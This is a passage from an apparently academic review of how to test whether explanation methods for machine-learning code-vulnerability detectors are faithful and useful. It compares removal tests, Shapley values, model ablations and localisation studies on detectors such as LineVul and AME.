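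Alavi and Williamson removed an input by shuffling it among the test examples, so that each example got a recording from another person or another moment. They measured accuracy with each of the 32 possible subsets of inputs left intact, and used the same shuffles every time so that random differences between shuffles would not affect the comparison.

Accuracy alone does not show which inputs a model uses. In one of their experiments, they retrained an earlier model, meant to decode brain activity, on sound recordings that accidentally revealed the correct answer. The model was right 49.9% of the time, about twice as often as chance, but shuffling the EEG did not change any of its decisions, so it was not using the EEG.

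Their own decoder did use the EEG. With the EEG as its only recorded input, it was right 69.2% of the time, and shuffling the EEG cost 39.7 percentage points. With all five inputs, accuracy rose to 81.7%, and shuffling everything cost 54.4 points. The Shapley values divide this total as follows:

| Input | Shapley value, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Part of the image the person is looking at | 28.7 |
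| EEG | 22.2 |
| Eye movements | 1.9 |
| Motion in the scene | 1.2 |
| Head movements | 0.4 |

The EEG's Shapley value fell from 39.7 to 22.2 points when the other inputs were added. Alavi and Williamson conclude that the decoder had come to rely less on the brain. The lower value does not prove this, though it may be true. In the example with two redundant features, A's Shapley value is 0.8 when the detector has only A. Adding B halves it to 0.4, even though A alone would still be enough for the full score.

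The five-input decoder's accuracy with only the EEG intact would help settle the matter, and it is already one of the 32 results the method requires. If this accuracy were still near 69%, the EEG would mostly be sharing credit with the other inputs. A much lower figure would suggest that the decoder had learned to make little use of the EEG.

Alavi and Williamson also tried to increase the EEG's credit by penalizing the decoder during training when it failed to use an input. The penalty made almost no difference, and it lowered the credit when they also hid random inputs during training. They see this as evidence that the measure is trustworthy, though it could also mean that the penalty was badly designed.

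The method would suit AME's overall ranking of features. Liu and colleagues could shuffle each feature among the test functions, measure accuracy for all 16 subsets, and report Shapley values instead of the share above threshold. A pattern that gives the same result for every test function would get a Shapley value of exactly 0, because shuffling it changes nothing. This probably applies to `callValueInvocation`, which the weights rank second for reentrancy.

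For a single function, the same pattern could still get a large value if it were replaced with "no". The detector might well classify `withdraw` as not vulnerable if the input indicated that it contained no `call.value` command. The pattern can therefore be decisive when the comparison is with functions that send no money this way, but useless for distinguishing between functions that all do.

### Tests of explanations in security

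Security researchers were already using removal tests to compare explanations before AME appeared. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria:

- descriptive accuracy: the score falls quickly when the highest-ranked features are removed
- sparsity: only a few features have high scores
- completeness: the method gives a usable explanation for every input
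- stability: repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency: the explanation arrives without delaying the analyst
- robustness: an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction

One of the four systems they tested was VulDeePecker, an early neural detector that reads snippets of C and C++ code, each up to 50 tokens (words or symbols) long. They replaced tokens with vectors of zeros, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the average score for the original label. The area under the resulting curve summarises how slowly the score fell, so a lower number is better. For stability, they ran each method three times and compared the ten highest-ranked tokens:

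| Explanation method | Area under the removal curve | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.446 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.574 | 1 |
| LRP (passes the score back through the network layer by layer) | 0.625 | 1 |
| LEMNA (fits several linear models around the input) | 0.764 | 0.416 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.440 |

Gradients were perfectly stable but almost the worst at finding tokens that mattered. AME's read-out weights would also be perfectly stable and would score well on completeness and efficiency, but the near-equal weights for `withdraw` would score badly on sparsity. Liu and colleagues did not test descriptive accuracy, the criterion closest to faithfulness.

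SHAP's poor result is weak evidence against exact Shapley values. Fifty tokens have about a quadrillion subsets, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a small random sample, which AME would not need. This sampling also explains why SHAP's results changed between runs.

The removal curve also has a weakness, since a snippet with some tokens replaced by zeros is unlike normal code. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address this. It masks the highest-ranked features, trains a new model on the masked data, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after masking random features.

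ROAR avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness. But it can give a correct explanation a poor score when features are redundant. If features A and B carry the same information and a detector uses only A, an explanation that ranks A first is correct. A model retrained without A can use B instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would suggest that A was unimportant to the original detector.

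Warnecke and colleagues also found that many of the tokens highlighted in individual explanations were semicolons, brackets and equality signs. They took this as a sign that VulDeePecker had overfitted, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data. A security expert would find such an explanation implausible, but it may be faithful, and it is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the detector.

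### Disabling parts of a language model

Removal tests also work on a network's internal parts. Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled layers, neurons and an attention head in Gemma-2-2b, the small language model they used to classify C and C++ code. They replaced a layer's values with their averages over the dataset, and set the outputs of single neurons or heads to zero. The test used only samples that the intact model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall:

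| Disabled part | Vulnerable code still classified correctly | Safe code still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 selected neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These experiments show that the disabled parts affect the model's prediction, which attention patterns alone could not show. But the drops for the four layers add up to far more than 100 percentage points, so they are not shares of the model's ability. The layers work in sequence, so damaging any one of them can make the prediction wrong.

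The 20 neurons were the ones in layer 7 that responded most strongly to vulnerable code compared with safe code. Losing about half the correct detections is a large effect for less than 0.2% of the layer. The published results include no test with 20 randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the loss is specific to this selection.

With the attention head disabled, the model flagged fewer vulnerable samples and still cleared almost all the safe ones. This is hard to reconcile with Al Atiiq and colleagues' view that the model flags code when its detectors of safe patterns, including this head, stay inactive. If that were right, disabling the head should have made the model flag more code.

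A simpler explanation is that the model tends to classify code as safe unless there is strong evidence of a vulnerability. The percentages in the table fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe samples. The full dataset contains 236 of each, so if the test included every correctly classified sample, the intact model classified only about 35% of the vulnerable samples correctly, compared with 94% of the safe ones. Almost any damage that weakens the evidence would then change predictions from "vulnerable" to "safe".

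The tested head ranked fifth in the comparison of attention patterns. The results table has no entry for the top-ranked head, so the test does not show whether higher-ranked heads have larger effects.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also tried replacing the model's internal values for vulnerable code with its average values for safe code. In layers 0 to 9, this changed fewer than 20% of the verdicts, even though the model had missed most vulnerable samples when layer 6 or 7 was disabled. The effect was greatest at layer 14, where more than 45% of the verdicts changed. Which layer looks most important therefore depends on what replaces its values, just as AME's Shapley values would depend on what replaces a missing pattern.

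## Do highly scored features point to the actual flaw?

A developer repairing `withdraw` needs to know where the code is wrong, but a removal test only shows what the detector's prediction depends on. In tests on C, C++ and Solidity code, the highest-scored lines were often not the flawed ones, even when the detector was right about the function. Sometimes this happens because the explanation wrongly identifies the code the detector relies on, and sometimes because the detector does rely on irrelevant code.

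### Two causes of the same wrong highlight

Suppose the simplified `withdraw` function also contains the comment "temporary fix", and a detector correctly flags it. The detector may depend on the order of the last two lines. It may also depend on the comment, if similar comments were common in the vulnerable functions it trained on. An explanation can highlight either one:

| | Explanation highlights the last two lines | Explanation highlights the comment |
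|---|---|---|
| **Detector depends on the last two lines** | Faithful and plausible | Neither faithful nor plausible |
| **Detector depends on the comment** | Plausible but not faithful | Faithful but not plausible |

Researchers usually compare the highlighted lines with lines known to be flawed. This gives the same result for both cells in a column, so it measures plausibility but can't show which row applies. If the highlight is on the comment, the developers need to find out whether to replace the explanation method or retrain the detector. If it is on the last two lines, they may trust a detector that will miss the same flaw in a function without the comment.

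Tung and colleagues' system, UntrustVul, looks for alerts with irrelevant highlights. They state that they assess plausibility and leave faithfulness to other methods. Many other localisation studies treat poor agreement between highlights and the actual flaw as evidence about the detector, but that conclusion requires a further test.

### How often the highlights match the flaw

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example. A detector that reads code as a series of tokens correctly flagged a function as vulnerable. The flaws were in three lines that call `sprintf`, which writes text into memory, but the highest scores were on two earlier lines that had nothing to do with the flaws. The scores came from LEMNA, which did worse than LIME in Warnecke and colleagues' removal test on a different detector, so either the detector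 or LEMNA could be at fault.

In the second example, a graph-based detector correctly flagged a function with a flaw on line 20, but the highest scores were on lines 3, 7 and 19, which all share data with line 20. A strict comparison would count this as a complete miss, although a developer who followed the variables would soon reach the flaw.

Two studies from 2025 show how much the result depends on the measure. Both applied integrated gradients to LineVul using BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions with their flawed lines marked. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) adds up the token scores in each line and counts every line with a positive total as a reason for the prediction. LineVul correctly flagged 937 of 1,055 vulnerable functions, and 62% of the flawed lines in them had a positive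 total. Pintore and colleagues measured an average agreement of only 0.096 on their scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a function has 20 lines, one of them flawed, and an explanation gives the flawed line a score of 1 and every other line 0.3. Al Debeyan and colleagues' measure counts any positive score, so it reports that the explanation found 100% of the flawed lines. Pintore and colleagues' measure gives an agreement of only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or 0.15, because the scores of the harmless lines lower it. Yet the explanation ranks the flawed line first, which is what a developer needs most.

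Neither number means much without a comparison with chance. If half of all lines had positive totals, half of the flawed lines would have them by chance, and 62% would be only a modest improvement. In BigVul, flawed lines make up a median of 7% of a vulnerable function. If every line in such a function had a random score between 0 and 1, the other measure, agreement, would be roughly 0.07.

Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors on different datasets and tested them all on BigVul. These are some of the results:

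| Training data | Detector | F1 score | Agreement, first-layer attention | Agreement, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.138 |

About 5.6% of the test functions were vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 score of about 0.11. The detectors trained on Devign scored barely higher, but their highlights matched the flawed lines about as well as those of the detectors with F1 scores above 0.9. This suggests that agreement of around 0.1 between highlights and flawed lines is close to what an uninformative explanation would give.

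Pintore and colleagues conclude that harmless lines drive most of the correct predictions. The results fit this conclusion, but they could also arise if the explanation methods failed to find what the detectors used. Agreement was also low when they used the other two methods, last-layer attention and a form of LRP adapted to attention. An error specific to one method is therefore less likely, although several methods can share an error. The measure also scores every vulnerable function the detector missed as 0, so it partly reflects how many flaws the detector finds.

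In one of their examples, the training data may explain why the detector focused on the wrong lines. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a function that copies a name with `strcpy`, which doesn't check whether the name fits. But the detector's attention was on lines further down, including a call to `memcpy`, another copying command. In Devign's vulnerable functions, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while only 36 of the functions contain `strcpy`. The detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a sign of danger. Replacing it with a harmless command and checking whether the label changes would test this.

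### Judging alerts without knowing the flaw

Tung and colleagues collected about 115,000 correct alerts from four detectors on four datasets. For each alert, they divided the number of lines that were both highlighted and flawed by the number that were either, and called the alert untrustworthy if the result was 0.5 or less. Depending on the detector and dataset, 64–93% of the alerts were untrustworthy.

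This threshold is strict. If a function has one flawed line and the explanation highlights that line and the condition that controls it, the overlap is exactly 0.5 and the alert counts as untrustworthy, even though many developers would be happy with such an explanation.

The detectors' confidence was little help in finding bad highlights. On BigVul, its correlation with the overlap ranged from −0.19 to 0.11 across the four detectors. A developer therefore can't assume that an alert with a probability of 99% has better highlights than one with 60%.

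UntrustVul is designed to identify untrustworthy alerts in new code, where the flawed lines are still unknown. Three language models vote on whether each highlighted line resembles past flawed lines. UntrustVul then checks whether the harmless-looking lines affect a suspicious one, for example by controlling whether the suspicious line runs. Each suspicious line adds its score to the total. A harmless-looking line that affects a suspicious one adds the sum of both lines' scores, divided by one more than the number of steps between them.

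In the 11-line function described earlier, LineVul gave the flawed line a weight of 0.08 and the condition that controls it 0.06. The condition is one step away, so the total is

$$0.08 + \frac{0.06 + 0.08}{2} = 0.15$$

SVulD, another detector, also flagged this function correctly but scored the flawed line 0.32 and the condition 0.13. The same calculation gives SVulD a total of about 0.55. Of the two detectors' highlights, only SVulD's would lead a developer straight to the flaw.

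UntrustVul's F1 score for spotting untrustworthy alerts was 82–94%, but this score is inflated because untrustworthy alerts are so common. Where they make up 90% of the total, labelling every alert as untrustworthy would give an F1 score of 95%. The AUC, which isn't inflated by this imbalance, was 70–88%, so UntrustVul does separate trustworthy alerts from untrustworthy ones better than chance.

Tung and colleagues also retrained language models that detect vulnerabilities on functions with such irrelevant lines inserted as code that never runs, so that the models would learn to ignore them. The F1 score of one model, GraphCodeBERT, rose from 0.29 to 0.36 on a dataset it had not trained on. This improvement is some evidence that the irrelevant highlights were not only mistakes by the explanation method, although varied training data can help for other reasons too.

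### Prompts and smart contracts

Language models that read code in a prompt have a similar problem. A 2026 thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, using prompts that contained the function to check and labelled examples of similar code. Of the 50 tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores, fewer than 2% were part of the flaw even when the model's answer was correct. Between 40% and 52% came from the examples.

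The examples are meant to influence the answer, so high scores on them could well be faithful. The percentages also need to be compared with each part's share of the prompt. If the examples make up half of the prompt, random tokens would come from them half the time. If 40 of the prompt's 2,000 tokens belong to the flaw, chance would give 2%. The result still matters to a developer, who would find at most one flawed token among the 50 on average.

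The evidence closest to AME comes from a smart contract detector that Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *ORACAL*, built from program graphs and security descriptions written by a language model. For each prediction, they took the ten graph nodes with the highest scores, found the corresponding lines, and compared them with lines that experts had marked by hand. These are the averages on one of two datasets:

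| Explanation method | Highlighted lines that experts marked | Marked lines that were highlighted | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 40.9% | 44.9% | 32.5% |
| GNNExplainer | 35.9% | 39.7% | 28.0% |
| Attention weights | 27.9% | 31.6% | 19.2% |

GNNExplainer, which IVDetect uses, searches for the important parts of the graph separately for each prediction, while PGExplainer trains one network to find them for all predictions. The attention weights ranked last on both datasets, although they are the only scores of the three that the detector itself uses.

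Tran and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contract that sends money in three places without checking whether the transfer succeeded. All three methods highlighted the three transfers. Attention also highlighted the pragma line at the top of the file, which specifies the compiler version. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is a poor guide to the flaw and recommend PGExplainer.

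The recommendation makes sense for finding the flaw. But the detector may actually use the pragma line as a clue, since contracts written for older compilers may have different flaws from those written for newer ones. If so, the attention weights would be the more faithful explanation, and PGExplainer's cleaner highlights would hide a defect in the detector. Rerunning the detector with only the version number changed would help settle this.

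### Explanations that pass a faithfulness test but miss the flaw

The two causes are easier to separate if researchers measure faithfulness as well as agreement with the flaw. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Beyond Fidelity*, for ten explanation methods and seven detectors. They used the BigVul dataset and SARD, a large public collection of mostly artificial examples of vulnerable code.

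They measure faithfulness with a removal test called fidelity. One version measures how far the predicted probability of a vulnerability falls after removing the highlighted parts, so a larger fall is better. The other keeps only the highlighted parts and gives a high score if the probability stays close to the original. On BigVul, even randomly chosen parts scored well on the second version, so Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on the first.

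They measured agreement by line coverage, the share of the flawed code that the explanation includes:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{flawed parts that the explanation highlights}}{\text{all flawed parts}}$$

They calculated coverage separately for the lines that trigger a flaw and the lines that a repair changes. In one example, a function reserves space for 50 characters and later copies 99 into it. The copying line triggers the flaw, but the repair changes the three earlier lines that set up the space. An explanation that highlights only those three lines covers 100% of the repair and 0% of the trigger.

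The same ambiguity affects `withdraw`. The transfer (`callValueInvocation`) triggers the attack, but the usual repair moves the line that reduces the balance (`balanceDeduction`). A high weight for either feature could count as correct, depending on which lines the researchers marked as flawed.

For IVDetect on the SARD data, GNNExplainer had a fidelity of 74–92%, but it covered only 7–64% of the triggering lines and 18–66% of the lines that repairs changed. Coverage probably varied partly because Cheng and colleagues tested explanations of one to seven parts, and longer explanations cover more. Even so, explanations that captured much of what IVDetect used often left out the flaw, which suggests that the detector relied partly on other code.

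The detector ReVeal correctly flagged two functions from the widely used programs tcpdump and curl as vulnerable, but all five graph-based explanation methods missed the line that the repair changed. In curl, the repair only replaced `len -= cut` with `len -= cut + 1`. The five methods also disagreed with one another, so they can't all have described ReVeal equally well. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor localisation both to the methods selecting the wrong features and to the detectors having learned irrelevant ones.

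### Repairing the flaw and checking the label

Changing the code and rerunning the detector can test whether it relies on irrelevant code, without any explanation method. A detector that flags a function because of a flaw should stop flagging it once the flaw is fixed, and should keep flagging it after changes that leave the flaw in place.

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, applied this idea to five detectors trained on SARD. They wrote rules that recognise ten kinds of flaw and edit the code automatically. One example reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies 10 whole numbers into it, which need more space. The edits work as follows:

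1. To keep the flaw, reserve one byte less or copy one byte more.
2. To remove the flaw, reserve as many bytes as the function copies, or copy only as many as fit.
3. Run the detector on each edited function and compare the label with the original one.

The label changed only about 2% of the time when an edit kept the flaw, but about 84% of "vulnerable" labels also stayed the same when an edit removed it. The 2% figure isn't evidence of understanding by itself, because a detector that flagged everything would never change a label.

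The table shows how often the label changed after a repair, for four of the ten flaws:

| Flaw | DeepWukong | ReVeal | DeepDFA | LineVul | SySeVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation of a buffer's size | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Buffer too small by one | 5% | 20% | 49% | 0% | 21% |
| Memory released twice | 0% | 31% | 17% | 0% | 92% |
| Memory used after release | 1% | 36% | 12% | 0% | 44% |

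LineVul never changed its label after any edit to one of the ten flaws. SySeVR changed its label after 92% of the repairs to code that released memory twice, but also after 36% of the edits that left this flaw in place, so it was partly reacting to any change in that code.

Das and colleagues also found that some detectors use an irrelevant feature. At the start of every function they inserted `if(0==1) return;`, a line that does nothing because its condition is never true. Yet recall fell by 29 percentage points for DeepWukong and 21 for ReVeal, so many vulnerable functions now passed as safe. The detectors probably learned to treat impossible conditions as a sign of repaired code, because 326 files in the training data contain repairs with similar conditions, such as `if(5!=5)`.

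A faithful explanation of these detectors would sometimes have to highlight a condition that can never be true. It would score poorly in a localisation study because it wouldn't match the known flawed lines, even though it would show the developers what to fix in the training data.

The test is limited because most code in SARD is simpler than real software. Das and colleagues also edited functions from the dataset they had trained the detectors on, so a detector may have given an edited function the same label because the function closely resembled one it had memorised. They checked the edits by hand in 363 of 6,525 files.

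Cheng and colleagues found similar behaviour when they repaired vulnerable functions by hand. The detectors still flagged many of these functions as vulnerable, but raised fewer false alarms on the repaired versions in the dataset. They had apparently learned to recognise the dataset's own repairs, which helps little when a developer repairs the same flaw in another way.

### LineVul's blind spots

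LineVul also reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, a limit that no explanation method could correct. Al Debeyan and colleagues looked at the attributions for the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed and found that this limit was the main cause of the misses. About 69% of the flawed lines in BigVul come after the first 512 tokens. When they replaced the language model inside LineVul with one that could read 1,024 tokens, recall rose from 88% to 93%.

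A flawed line beyond LineVul's input limit cannot influence the prediction, so a faithful explanation can't highlight it. Of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions, 426 exceed this limit. LineVul missed 118 vulnerable functions in total, so even if all of them were over the limit, it correctly flagged at least 308 functions from truncated input. Some of these may have flawed lines before the cutoff, but if all of a function's flawed lines come after that point, LineVul must have based its prediction on other code.

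In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one comment line had a positive total score. Comments don't affect what a program does, so either LineVul had learned to use them or integrated gradients scored them incorrectly. Deleting the comments from the test functions and running the trained LineVul again would show which.

Al Debeyan and colleagues instead retrained LineVul on cleaned data, removing all comments and adding repaired versions of the vulnerable functions as safe examples. The F1 score rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of flawed lines with a positive total rose from 62% to 68%. LineVul therefore didn't need comments to do well, but this doesn't show how much the original version used them. The cleaning also removed about 3,200 functions labelled vulnerable whose repairs had changed only comments, so better labels may account for part of the improvement.

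### Expert patterns always look relevant

AME's expert patterns avoid some of these problems. Each pattern has a name and, when it appears in a function, a location in the code, so a developer can read and check a warning about it within seconds, even if its weight isn't faithful. Comments and pragma lines can't affect any of the patterns.

The other features are harder to locate in the code. An absent pattern does not correspond to any line, so a warning about a missing balance check can only describe what the developer should add. The graph feature summarises the whole function, and tracing it to particular lines would require a tool such as GNNExplainer.

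Agreement with experts is also a very weak test of AME's weights because the patterns are readable. All three patterns in `withdraw` concern lines that an expert would examine, so a warning that picked one at random would always look sensible. When LineVul highlights a comment, a developer can see that something may be wrong. AME has no pattern that would look as out of place, so a wrong weight is much harder to notice.

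Das and colleagues' approach would be more informative. For `withdraw`, three edits would go a long way:

| Edit | Is the flaw still there? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the variable `amount` | Yes | Vulnerable |
| Set the balance to 0 before sending the money | No | Safe |
| Add a lock that blocks a second call until the first has finished | No | Safe |

The second edit changes `balanceDeduction` from "yes" to "no". If AME still flagged the function, it would be relying on something other than the late deduction, perhaps the mere presence of `call.value`.

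The lock is a harder test because it prevents the attack but leaves all three patterns at "yes". The function still checks the balance, sends the money with `call.value` and reduces the balance afterwards. AME could detect the repair only through the graph feature. If it failed, it might warn the developer about `balanceDeduction`, which would describe the code accurately even though the function was safe.

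### Would the warnings help developers?

False alarms like this one matter for the warnings that Liu and colleagues propose. About 14% of the functions that AME flagged for reentrancy were safe. A warning about a safe function can still name a real pattern in the code, so it may look as convincing as a correct warning. Localisation studies don't measure this problem because a safe function has no flawed lines to compare with the highlights. Cheng and colleagues examined only correct alerts, as did Tung and colleagues.

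Close agreement between an explanation and the flawed lines also doesn't prove that the explanation saves time. Tran and colleagues base their description of their explanations as "auditor-friendly" on overlap scores, which measure only how well the highlights match expert annotations. An auditor might have found the three unchecked transfers just as quickly without the highlights. Liu and colleagues don't report testing AME's warnings with developers.

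Such a test would have to separate the value of the patterns from that of the weights. Developers could examine the same flagged functions, some vulnerable and some safe, in four groups:

- The first group sees only AME's label.
- The second also sees a list of the patterns that the function has.
- The third sees the list with AME's weights.
- The fourth sees the list with the weights shuffled among the patterns.

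The researchers would record how many flaws each group found, how many false alarms it recognised, and how long it took. If the developers with AME's weights did no better than those with the plain list, AME's warnings could omit the weights. If they did better than the group with the list but no better than the group with shuffled weights, the benefit would come from showing any numbers, right or wrong.
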